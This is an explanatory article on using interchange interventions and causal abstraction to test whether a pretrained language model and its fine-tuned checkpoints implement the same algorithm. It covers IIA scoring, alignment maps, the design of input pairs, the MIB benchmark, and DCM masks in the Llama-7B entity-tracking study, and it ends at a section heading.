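# Interchange interventions for testing whether a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version implement the same algorithm

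## What "the same algorithm" means and how swapping activations tests it

An interchange intervention is an experiment in which a researcher runs a neural network on one input, records part of its internal state, then runs it on another input and overwrites the same part with the recorded values. If the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts, that is evidence that the overwritten part holds an intermediate quantity in that algorithm. The method dates from 2020, and researchers now also use it to compare a pretrained language model with the same model after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning changes the model's answers, but it may or may not change how the model computes them. Researchers who have studied the pretrained model want to know whether it does before they apply their findings to the fine-tuned one.

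A language model is a large function that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its weights are the adjustable numbers inside the function. Training changes the weights step by step, and a checkpoint is one saved set of them. Training on a large amount of general text produces the pretrained checkpoint. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower material, such as arithmetic problems, and produces a fine-tuned checkpoint, usually with the same architecture and somewhat different weights. For each token in a text, a checkpoint computes a list of numbers at every layer. These lists are its hidden states, or activations, and they depend on both the input and the weights. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. An experimenter overwrites the hidden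 state at a site, which is either a layer and token position or a set of attention heads.

### Equal answers, different computations

Two networks can agree on nearly every question and still work differently inside. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hard-coded six procedures into transformers. Each procedure checks whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and check the result, while the other two count and look for duplicates. They generated a hundred networks with different weights and architectures from each procedure, and all six hundred reached at least 96% accuracy, so high accuracy doesn't show whether a network sorts or counts.

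Ordinary training also produces such splits. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes small networks that learned to add around a clock face (8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial). Some use one algorithm and some another, and which one a network learns changes sharply with its width and attention strength. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, at a coarser level of description, both types of network use the same procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

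Both findings can be true because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. The sorting networks raise the same difficulty. On Sun and Toneva's measure of agreement between internal representations, different sorting procedures score 0.43 against one another on average and 0.01 against the counting procedures. Whether the sorting procedures count as four algorithms or one depends on whether the direction of the sort matters to the person asking. A claim that fine-tuning "preserved the algorithm" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the algorithm, including the intermediate quantities it must compute. The specification is usually a high-level model, which is a small causal graph of variables with a rule for computing each variable from those before it.

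### One swap by hand

The standard teaching example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists use to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects, split into a left pair and a right pair, and the answer is True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, written (x1 == x2) == (x3 == x4). An obvious high-level model has two intermediate variables, left equality and right equality, and a final rule that compares them.

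In this example, the recipient input, whose run the experimenter will alter, is (A, A, B, C). Its left pair is equal and its right pair is not, so the answer is False. The source input, which supplies the value to copy, is (A, B, C, C).

| Run of the high-level model | Left equality | Right equality | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient (A, A, B, C) | True | False | False |
| Source (A, B, C, C) | False | True | False |
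| Recipient with the source's left equality | False | False | True |

The last answer, True, is the expected output. This is a good pair because the recipient and the source both give False on their own. If the swap has no effect, the output stays False. If we copy the entire hidden layer instead of only the part that holds left equality, the recipient's run becomes the source's run, and the output is again False. Swapping in left equality alone gives True, but so does swapping in right equality alone, so we cannot tell from this pair which of the two a site holds.

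In the network, the experimenter does the same thing without knowing where the variable is. They guess a site, record its values on (A, B, C, C), write those values in while running the network on (A, A, B, C), and check the output. One success is weak evidence because the task has only two possible answers, so they repeat the swap over many pairs. For some pairs, the swap should not change the output. For example, the source (D, D, E, E) has an equal left pair, as (A, A, B, C) does, so swapping left equality should leave the output False, whereas swapping right equality would make it True.

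The same pair of inputs can also distinguish between rival hypotheses. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares the two-variable model with one whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, with everything else computed in the last step. That model also solves the task perfectly. But both inputs above begin with A, so swapping the first object changes nothing and the model predicts False, while the two-variable model predicts True. A third candidate, which computes left equality early and leaves the right pair for the end, also predicts True. Distinguishing it from the two-variable model requires swapping right equality as well.

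### When a high-level model abstracts a network

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) first used this name for the operation in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word and may contain "not". Their hypothesised algorithm first works out how the two words are related, then reverses the relation if there is a negation. They ran about seven million swaps, one for every pair of examples, at the most promising of 36 sites. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every swap gave the result the algorithm predicted. These groups are small compared with the full set of more than 2,500 examples, but far larger than would be expected by chance. The researchers acknowledged that the method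 was "not yet formally grounded".

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) grounded activation swapping in the theory of causal abstraction. In its three-step procedure, researchers write a high-level model, search for the parts of the network that might correspond to the model's variables, and test the correspondence with swaps. The paper illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by computing x + y first. If the network does compute x + y first, running it on (1, 2, 3) with the partial sum from (4, 5, 6) swapped in should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

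A high-level model abstracts a network when each of its variables has its own part of the network's state, with a rule for reading the variable's value from that part, and interventions agree at the two levels. They agree when intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the high-level model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory and breaks the translation into three operations: ignoring neurons that correspond to no high-level variable, merging groups of neurons into single variables, and merging many numerical values into a few symbolic ones. For hierarchical equality on zeros and ones, a hand-built network might have two neurons that compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1). These are equal exactly when x1 = x2, in which case both are zero. The pair of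 neurons therefore corresponds to the left-equality variable, whose value is read by checking whether the two neurons are equal.

Interventions are needed because a network may contain information that it never uses. A small classifier (a probe) trained to read left equality from the hidden state could succeed even if the network did not use that information. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues constructed an adding network with three hidden units, which hold x + y, z, and the full sum. A probe finds x + y without error, but swapping the activation of the unit that holds it does not change the output, because only the full sum feeds the output.

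The same work includes an early comparison between a BERT fine-tuned on a hard inference task and one with no fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that the fine-tuned model partly implemented the hypothesised structure, while the weaker baselines did not. This is weak evidence about what pretraining had built, because a network that has never learned the task's labels cannot output the expected ones, whatever it computes internally.

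### The score

Abstraction in the strict sense is all or nothing, and large trained networks rarely achieve it. The graded version is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the expected output. For n pairs of a recipient r and a source s,

IIA = (1/n) · Σ 1{ N(r; site ← s) = H(r; V ← s) }

Here N(r; site ← s) is the network's answer on r when the site is set to its value on s, and H(r; V ← s) is the high-level model's answer when the variable V is set in the same way. The term in braces is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. If every source is identical to its recipient, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the high-level model. Checking every intervention is feasible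 only for toy problems. With three shapes, hierarchical equality has 81 inputs and 6,561 ordered pairs for each variable, and swapping both variables at once, each from its own source, takes 531,441 combinations. For a language model, one samples pairs and should compute IIA on pairs that were not used to find the site.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that answers all four of its possible inputs correctly but has imperfect IIA. The network computes "x1 and x2" with two hidden neurons, h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2 and h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2, and outputs True when h1 + h2 exceeds 1. If h1 stands for the first input and h2 for the second, swapping h1 from source (1, 0) into recipient (0, 1) should produce True, because both inputs now count as true. But the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs False. Six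 of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an IIA of 81.25%. One training step aimed at a failed swap raises IIA to 100% and leaves the four ordinary answers unchanged, so the networks before and after it are in effect two successive checkpoints that no test of behaviour could distinguish.

### A variable can move while the algorithm stays

That verdict rests on the assumption that each variable has its own neuron. The assumption fails in another small "and" network, from Geiger and colleagues' 2023 work on learned alignments. This network rotates its input (x1, x2) by 20 degrees to get its hidden state (h1, h2), and outputs True when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. Swapping h1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs False, whereas the same swap of x1 in the high-level model gives True. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees recovers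 x1 and x2 as its two coordinates. If we swap the first coordinate and then rotate forward again, every intervention succeeds.

Suppose a pretrained checkpoint kept the two inputs in separate neurons, and fine-tuning turned it into this network. Fine-tuning would have changed the encoding but not the algorithm. An experimenter who kept swapping the first neuron would wrongly conclude that the algorithm had changed. To avoid this error, the experimenter needs an alignment map, which is an invertible function, often a rotation, that transforms the activations to expose the coordinates hypothesized to hold a variable.

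In trained networks, such a map can raise IIA a lot. On hierarchical equality, where chance is 0.50, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 0.73 with their best assignment of variables to groups of neurons and 1.00 with a learned rotation. When they tried to split the left-equality coordinates further, into a part that stores the first object itself, they got 0.51. The network therefore appears to store the equality relation and not just the objects. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to train the rotation.

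Allowing more kinds of maps makes the test easier to pass. The network that scored 81.25% would also pass if any invertible linear map were allowed, since its hidden layer is an invertible linear function of the inputs and undoing that function recovers x1 and x2 exactly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives another example, a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes left equality and, separately, the final answer directly from all four inputs. The circuit has no variable for right equality, but comparing the answer with left equality yields it. An unrestricted map can therefore construct the missing variable, and the circuit counts as running the two-variable algorithm. For this reason, the paper defines implementation relative to a permitted class of maps, and a reported match between two checkpoints means little unless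 that class is stated.

### Five claims about two checkpoints

"The same algorithm" can stand for any of the following, and each calls for its own test.

- The checkpoints give the same outputs. Comparing answers is enough.
- The same high-level model fits each of them. The experimenter looks for the variable in each checkpoint separately and compares the two IIAs. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation by gradient descent, serves for this.
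- The same sites carry the variable. Desiderata-based component masking (DCM) learns which components, such as attention heads, to patch so that a specified output results. Applying the selection from one checkpoint to the other without retraining, a frozen transfer, tests whether the location has survived.
- The same subspace carries it, meaning the same directions within the state at a site. Here the frozen transfer is of a rotation learned by DAS.
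- A value computed by one checkpoint works in the other after a learned translation. Model alignment search (MAS) learns one map per model for this purpose.

The claims can't simply be ranked from weakest to strongest. If a frozen subspace scores well in both checkpoints, then one high-level model fits both, at least as far as IIA can establish it. But one high-level model can also fit both when the frozen subspace scores poorly. In the rotated network, for example, the frozen subspace would miss the variable, but running DAS afresh would find it, and exchanging values through learned maps might too.

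Finding that two models rely on the same site is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it seems. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests language models at different stages of training, using sentences in which one name occurs twice and the correct continuation is the other name. At an early checkpoint, a model with 160 million parameters preferred the repeated name by an average of 0.753 in the raw scores. Replacing the state at that name's second occurrence with a random one made the model favour the correct name by 0.167, so the original state had been pushing it towards the error. In the mature model, the state at the same position pushes towards the correct name, so an experiment that only located the important state would miss the change.

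Failed swaps also need careful interpretation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry digit of written addition in checkpoints from successive stages of training after pretraining. Neither a learned subspace nor the direct transfer of short stretches of hidden state supported a simple account of how a checkpoint computes the carry. The paper states that this does not show the information is absent. A low IIA could also mean that the site was wrong, the map was too rigid, or the carry was spread over more positions than the swap covered, and the score alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

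## Choosing the hypothesis and the input pairs

Before working with either checkpoint, the experimenter writes down the high-level model to be tested and at least one rival that solves the same task another way. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability at Scale* for Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Alpaca had to decide whether a price lay between two bounds, and the researchers wrote four algorithms that solve this task perfectly. The first has one intermediate variable, which records whether the price exceeds the lower bound. The second checks each bound separately and combines the results. The third compares the price's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the interval, and the fourth stores the interval as a single variable.

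IIA reached or exceeded Alpaca's task accuracy of 85% for the two boundary-checking algorithms, but peaked at about 72% for the other two. The gap is wider when measured against a random rotation, which scores about 50% for the boundary-checking algorithms and 60% for the others, whose swaps change the expected output less often. Both boundary-checking algorithms can pass the test because the first is a coarser description of the second.

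### Pairs that separate two algorithms

A rival algorithm is useful for comparison only if some input pairs give the two algorithms different expected outputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates a swap with the sum of three numbers. The recipient is (4, 2, 8), which sums to 14, and the source is (3, 9, 7). If the network adds the first two numbers first, swapping in the source's partial sum should give (3 + 9) + 8 = 20. (The paper's figure adds 3 and 9 to make 11 and so expects 19, which is also the source's total.) If the network instead adds the last two numbers first, the swap should give 4 + (9 + 7), which is also 20, so this pair can't distinguish between the two algorithms.

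Changing the source to (3, 9, 5) fixes this. The first algorithm still predicts 20, but the rival predicts 4 + 14 = 18. A swap with no effect would leave 14, and copying the entire state would give 17, so each of the four possibilities gives a different output.

The two predictions coincide whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount between recipient and source. With digits drawn at random from 0 to 9, that happens in about 7% of pairs, so random sampling would mostly avoid the problem here. Hand-designed pairs can be worse. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for the carry digit in two-digit addition in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models. Suppose the recipient is 17 + 25 = 42 and the source is 13 + 25 = 38. Swapping the carry from 1 to 0 should give 32. But if the site holds the tens digit of the answer instead, the swap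 replaces 4 with 3 and also gives 32. The source 30 + 47 = 77 distinguishes the two possibilities, because swapping the carry still gives 32 but swapping the tens digit gives 72.

When Mueller and colleagues used input pairs that differed only in the carry, Llama 3.1 8B seemed to hold the carry at the last token in its middle layers. The same test failed completely on random pairs, and they concluded that the site probably held the tens digit. Someone who compared two checkpoints using only the first set of pairs could have reported that fine-tuning preserved a carry variable, even though neither checkpoint had one.

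### How MIB builds its pairs

MIB assigns every input a fixed set of altered versions, called counterfactuals, which serve as sources. The set is fixed because changing the source changes the task. For example, replacing a name with its competitor in the sentence tests something different from replacing it with a random name. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition built on MIB that kept the same rule. Applying this rule to two checkpoints means drawing up one list of pairs in advance and running both checkpoints on it.

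MIB's multiple-choice questions show how the counterfactuals work. The high-level model first finds the position of the correct option and then retrieves the letter beside it. One recipient input contains the statement that salmon meat is pink, a question about its colour, and the options A grey, B black, C white and D pink, so the correct answer is D.

| Source | Source's answer | Expected output if position is swapped | Expected output if letter is swapped |
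|---|---|---|---|
| Pink moves to third place | C | C | C |
| Letters become E, Z, F, L | L | D | L |
| Both changes | F | C | F |

Only the last kind of source gives two predictions that differ from each other and from the original answer. MIB reports the average over all three kinds, which can make poor performance on the hardest kind difficult to see. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) retrained DAS to find the position variable at one site in Google's Gemma-2 2B. DAS scored 100% on the first kind, 89.5% on the second and 85.6% on the third.

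An intervention that does nothing scores the share of pairs whose expected output stays the same. For the position variable that score is 33%, because one of the three kinds of source leaves the expected output at D. In MIB's name-completion task, swapping only the identity of the repeated name never changes which name the model should give, so doing nothing has an IIA of 100%. MIB therefore scores this task by the difference between the two names' raw scores. For questions about a city's country, continent or language, half the recipients are about the attribute being swapped and half are about another attribute, which should stay the same. Whole-state patching changes everything at once and averages only 45% to 53% across layers.

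Matching recipients and sources carefully seems to matter less when training an alignment map than when testing one. When Muratore and Mathis shuffled which source went with which recipient during training, performance fell by between 0.1 and 1.3 points. It fell by 5.6 points when they drew the sources from a narrower pool of prompts.

### Several algorithms can pass

More than one algorithm can reach a perfect IIA on the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One computed exclusive-or with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They tested two algorithms on it, and both reached an IIA of 1, through a total of 159 different minimal mappings from variables to neurons.

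For another network of the same size, they listed all 56 formulas for exclusive-or that nest "and", "or" and "not" up to three levels deep. Four fitted perfectly, through twelve mappings. In their basic setup, an average of 2.7 algorithms fitted each network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one.

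Some of this variety is superficial. Two of the four formulas, "A or B, but not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons with the labels true and false reversed. The other two add a redundant check. Many readers would consider all four formulas variants of one algorithm, although the mappings disagree about location, since either of two neurons can stand for "A or B". Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to four. The counts from these toy networks may not carry over to large language models, which learn many tasks, but nobody can run the same enumeration on models that large.

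Preferring the simplest explanation does not always leave only one candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network swaps two minimal explanations, so neither is simpler. It argues that anyone who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

Two checkpoints can both fit one hypothesis and still differ. Suppose the pretrained checkpoint fits both the hypothesis and a rival, while the fine-tuned checkpoint fits only the hypothesis. An experimenter who tested only the hypothesis would find a match in both and miss the change. The experimenter should therefore test every rival on both checkpoints and compare all the scores. Even if the scores match, the checkpoints could still differ in whether they fit an algorithm that nobody wrote down.

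Sun and Toneva compare models without naming the algorithm. They generate variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, then check whether similarity between hidden states reveals which model a variant came from. On the name-completion task, models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.13 against each other on average, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. The method requires knowing beforehand which components matter. A fine-tuned checkpoint also inherits most of its hidden states from the pretrained one, so a high score for such a pair would probably be weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than the same score for two models with separate origins.

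### When one checkpoint is better at the task

Fine-tuning usually raises task accuracy, which distorts the comparison. The high-level model always computes the right answer, so a network that errs without an intervention will often miss the expected output after one. Wu and colleagues found that task accuracy limits IIA "for the most part", though a swap can occasionally push a network into a better state. If the pretrained checkpoint answers 66% of inputs correctly and the fine-tuned one 82%, the fine-tuned one could therefore have an IIA up to 16 points higher while running the same algorithm.

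One remedy is to keep only the pairs whose recipient and source both checkpoints answer correctly. MIB applies this filter to single models. With accuracies of 66% and 82%, both checkpoints are right on between 48% and 66% of inputs, depending on how far their errors overlap. If recipients and sources are drawn independently, between 23% and 44% of pairs remain. The remaining pairs are not a random sample, because the filter removes every input that only the fine-tuned checkpoint answers correctly, and a new algorithm would be most likely to show on those inputs.

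The filter can also remove the most informative pairs. In MIB's multiple-choice task, Gemma-2 2B answers all the original questions correctly but only 70% of those with random letters, and the smaller Qwen-2.5 0.5B falls from 100% to 52%. In Muratore and Mathis's test set for Gemma, the filter left 50 pairs in which only the position changed, 35 in which only the letters changed and 37 in which both did. A report should give how many pairs of each kind survive. Where accuracy is high, the experimenter can skip the filter, as *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) did in one experiment with models that answered at least 89% of prompts correctly.

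Another remedy keeps every pair and rescales the score. Wu and colleagues placed IIA on a scale from the score of always guessing the commonest answer to the model's task accuracy:

relative IIA = (IIA − guessing score) / (task accuracy − guessing score)

With a guessing score of 0.50, an IIA of 0.62 in the pretrained checkpoint becomes 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75, and an IIA of 0.74 in the fine-tuned one becomes 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75. The twelve-point difference disappears. But the pretrained checkpoint has a smaller denominator, so an error of one point in its IIA moves its relative score by about six points, compared with three for the fine-tuned checkpoint. The relative score can also exceed 1, because IIA can be higher than accuracy.

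The third option is to change the target, so that a swap should produce what the model itself would answer, right or wrong. In Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), the experimenter lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them. The unaltered model supplies the rest. For a multiple-choice question, its probabilities for the four labels, rescaled to sum to 1, form its reading:

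qᵢ = p(oᵢ) / Σⱼ p(oⱼ)

If the model gives the second label a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05, the reading is about (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). PSI then learns a subspace that, when swapped, gives the recipient the source's reading, position by position. The source's reading is an equally good target when the model answers the source incorrectly.

Muratore and Mathis tested this on school science questions, using Gemma-2 2B, which answered 79.7% of the training set correctly. They trained on all 2,241 questions, including those the model answered wrongly, and tested on 589 new pairs. After the swap, the recipient gave the source's answer in 94.8% of pairs, compared with 92.4% for a subspace trained on correct answers. On the 111 pairs whose source the model had answered wrongly, the figures were 85.9% and 72.1%. Most of this gain came from preserving the model's confidence. A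 target that kept only the model's top answer and that answer's probability reached 84.7%. On MIB's own score, which rewards the correct answer, training on correct answers scored slightly higher, at 71.5% compared with 70.0%.

Dropping the correctness filter lowered PSI only slightly. On the simpler colour questions, it fell from 90.2% to 89.3% in Gemma and from 99.6% to 97.8% in Qwen, where the unfiltered runs varied by about three points across random seeds.

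These tests covered single models, but the approach suits a comparison of two checkpoints because it measures each against its own answers. However, the rule for changing the answer does not specify how the model reaches it, so the test cannot distinguish rival hypotheses that share the rule. The target is also only as clear as the model's preference among answers. On the questions about cities, where Gemma's top answer for the continent was correct on only 43.8% of prompts, PSI did worse than DAS for every variable and model. A weak pretrained checkpoint might well have the same problem. It is safest to report two scores for both checkpoints: the filtered score and a score on all pairs that uses each checkpoint's own answers.

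### Held-out inputs, prompts and tokens

A learned map can fit the particular words in its training pairs, so the test pairs should contain new ones. For name completion, MIB divides 43 sentence templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into four groups with no overlap, one for each split of the data. For arithmetic, it phrases each sum in six ways. The test pairs should also contain new answers, because a map trained on only a few answer tokens may learn to promote those tokens instead of carrying the variable. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on questions with capital letters as labels and tested them on other labels. With lowercase letters, every learned subspace scored 100%. When the recipient had digits as labels and the source had capital letters, the swap succeeded on only 45% to 49% of pairs, although Gemma answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. Natural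 questions also need a check for duplicates. Muratore and Mathis removed four test questions whose text appeared in the training set.

Both checkpoints should receive exactly the same text, split into the same tokens. MIB uses a name only if it is a single token in all of its models. Numbers are harder to handle because Llama 3.1 encodes a multi-digit number as one token, while Gemma and Qwen use one token per digit. "The last token of the second number" therefore holds different information in Llama than in the other two. A fine-tuned checkpoint normally keeps the pretrained model's tokeniser, but its developers may have added special tokens.

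Chat templates cause a subtler mismatch. Many fine-tuned models take input with markers around the user's message, whereas a pretrained checkpoint takes plain text. The opening markers shift every later token, so the twelfth token is no longer the same word in both prompts. After the closing markers are added, the final position, where the model begins its answer, no longer holds the last word of the question. Defining sites by role, such as "the letter of the correct option", corrects for the shift. MIB does this even within a single model, because its questions vary in length. Defining sites by role does not fix the mismatch at the final position, because the markers also change the context from which the model computes its hidden states. The cleanest comparison is to run both checkpoints on the same plain text, then repeat the test with the template in both. If the checkpoints match in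 plain text but the fine-tuned one behaves differently under its template, the difference may come from the prompt rather than the weights.

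## Testing attention heads with trained masks: entity tracking in Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions

Once the hypotheses and input pairs are fixed, the experimenter must find the parts of the network that carry each variable. Llama-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has 1,024 attention heads. An experimenter can patch one head at a time by copying its output from the source run into the recipient run. But if several heads carry a variable together, patching any one of them may hardly change the output. Testing every combination is infeasible because even 40 heads have about a trillion subsets. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) introduced desiderata-based component masking (DCM), which uses gradient descent to find a suitable combination.

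### How DCM trains a mask

The experimenter first writes down what should happen when the right components are patched. Each requirement (a "desideratum") is a set of triples, each with a recipient input, a source input and a target output. Davies and colleagues call the two inputs the original and the alternate. The target can be the recipient's own answer, the source's answer or a third answer that neither input gives.

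They used the method to look for the components of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of x in short arithmetic problems. Suppose the recipient sets x = 64 and y = 23 and ends with x + y, so the answer is 87. For the value requirement, the source changes only x, to 31, and the target is the source's answer, 54. For the operation requirement, the source keeps both values but ends with x − y, which gives 41. The target is still 87 because x has not changed. A component that holds the finished answer meets the value requirement but fails the operation requirement, since patching it would produce 41.

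Every candidate component i then gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. During the recipient's run, the component's output becomes

wᵢ · v + (1 − wᵢ) · v_source

where v is its output in the current run and v_source is its recorded output on the source. A weight of 1 leaves the component alone and a weight of 0 patches it completely. Values in between don't correspond to any real swap, but they let gradient descent adjust the weights smoothly. Patches in early layers also change v in later layers, so training takes account of how the components work together.

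Training changes only the mask, not the network. The loss combines the distance between the output and the target with a penalty for patching many components. Davies and colleagues kept the mask weights between 0 and 1 during training and rounded each to 0 or 1 afterward, which typically made little difference. They trained on 90 examples and tested the rounded mask on another 90. The mask covered all 1,640 attention heads and MLPs (the blocks that process each token position separately), and the researchers patched only each component's output at the final token.

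| Mask | Value requirement met | Operation requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| No patching | 18% | 91% |
| Trained on the value requirement only | 93% | 11% |
| Trained on both requirements | 84% | 82% |

The 18% in the top row is probably due to the scoring, which counted only the first digit of the answer, and two answers can share that digit. The two trained masks each contained ten components but shared only one. Training on the value requirement alone selected ten MLPs, mostly in late layers, which probably write the finished answer. Training on both requirements selected nine attention heads, mostly in the middle of the model, and one MLP. This second mask also worked on multiplication, which was not in the training data, with scores of 84% and 91%.

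Someone comparing two checkpoints could easily make the same mistake. A mask trained on the value requirement alone might transfer perfectly from one checkpoint to the other, but this would show only that both write their answers in the same place.

### The box task and the four checkpoints

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used DCM to compare Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. The task was entity tracking, which means keeping track of what a text says about each thing it mentions. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". The list names each object before its box, but the final sentence names the box first, so a model can't succeed by finding the same phrase earlier in the text and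 continuing it.

Vicuna-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on conversations users had shared. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B are Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic. Goat was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, and FLoat was trained without it. Although the arithmetic data didn't involve boxes, both arithmetic models were much better at the box task than Llama-7B.

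Before training any masks, Prakash and colleagues searched Llama-7B for its circuit, meaning the set of heads that does most of the work. They used path patching, which replaces the signal passing from one head to another with its value on a scrambled prompt and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Working backwards from the answer, they found four groups of heads:

- Group D acts where the list mentions the queried box, and gathers information from that clause.
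- Group C acts at the box label in the question and looks back to the earlier mention of the label.
- Group B acts at the last token and reads from the label in the question.
- Group A acts at the last token in later layers, looks at the correct object in the list and copies it to the output.

The researchers started with 90 entries and removed those that contributed less than 1%, which left 72. These comprise 67 different heads, because some heads act at more than one position and appear in more than one group. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output and measured accuracy again. They did this first in Llama-7B and then in the other three models, using the same 72 entries.

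| Checkpoint | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only Llama-7B's circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored between 0% and 1%. So the heads that matter in Llama-7B still matter after fine-tuning, but this doesn't show what information they carry.

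### Three hypotheses and their triples

A head that helps answer the question might carry the object itself, the label of the queried box, or the position of the correct object in the list. The team wrote a set of triples for each possibility. In a shortened version with three boxes, the recipient places a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X, so the answer without intervention is "document". Every source places a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and the sources differ only in their questions.

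| Hypothesis | Box in the source's question | Target after patching |
|---|---|---|
| The heads carry the object | B | cup |
| The heads carry the box label | Y | pot |
| The heads carry the position | C | cross |

If patching produces "cup", the heads must have carried the object, because the recipient contains no cup. Heads that carried only the position would have produced "pot", the second object in the recipient's list. In the label triple, the expected answer is "pot" because the recipient has a pot in Box Y. In the position triple, the expected answer is "cross", because the source's answer, "computer", is third in its list and the cross is third in the recipient's. The source mentions neither a cross nor a Box Z, so copying an object or a label could not produce "cross".

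For each group of heads, Prakash and colleagues trained one mask per hypothesis, on 1,000 triples generated for the purpose. They minimised

L = −(raw score of the target) + 0.01 · Σ (1 − wᵢ)

with the sum running over the heads in the group. Each fully patched head adds 0.01 to the loss, so the mask will tend to include any head whose patching raises the target's raw score by more than that. This is a low bar, and a heavier penalty could have selected fewer heads.

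The object mask selected all 40 heads in Group A. The position mask selected 5 of the 7 heads in Group B and 14 of the 20 in Group C. None of the three hypotheses fitted Group D. The team therefore proposed that Group C detects the correct object's position in the list, Group B transmits that position to the last token, and Group A uses it to find and fetch the object. The team named the Group D heads "Structure Reader" heads after what these heads attend to, but did not establish what they pass on.

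### Applying the masks unchanged

They then patched the selected heads on 500 new triples in Llama-7B, Vicuna, Goat and FLoat, repeating the test ten times with different samples. They used the heads chosen in Llama-7B for all four models. Keeping the mask fixed is the best feature of the study, because the mask could not adjust to each fine-tuned model. If they had trained a new mask for each model, every mask could have selected whichever heads happened to give the target, and a match would have been little evidence that the variable had stayed in place.

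The heads kept their roles in all three fine-tuned models. The Group A heads still supplied the object, and more reliably than in Llama-7B, by 20% in Goat. The position heads in Groups B and C scored about the same in Vicuna and Goat as in Llama-7B, and higher in FLoat. When the team copied the Group A outputs of Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B on the same prompt, Llama-7B matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which is evidence that head outputs are compatible across these checkpoints. The team concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced the existing mechanism rather than replaced it.

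Goat's task accuracy is 24% higher than Llama-7B's in relative terms, which could by itself explain Group A's better retrieval. If Goat's position heads score no higher than Llama-7B's, they account for a smaller share of Goat's task accuracy. Goat may then depend less on position, or it may spread position information over heads that the frozen mask leaves out.

The position scores also seem to have been low in absolute terms. In a follow-up on the Group B heads, Prakash and colleagues altered the source prompts to learn what "position" meant. Accuracy was between 34% and 38% when they added irrelevant text or changed the commas. They took this to mean that these changes didn't matter, so accuracy on the standard test was presumably about the same. Accuracy fell to 20% when they mentioned extra boxes before the correct clause, and to 18% when they changed "is in" to "is not in" for the queried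 box. They inferred that the heads count box-object pairs from the start of the list rather than tokens. But even in the best case, more than 60% of the patches failed to give the expected object, and Llama-7B's own error rate of 34% can explain only part of that.

### Was an existing mechanism enhanced?

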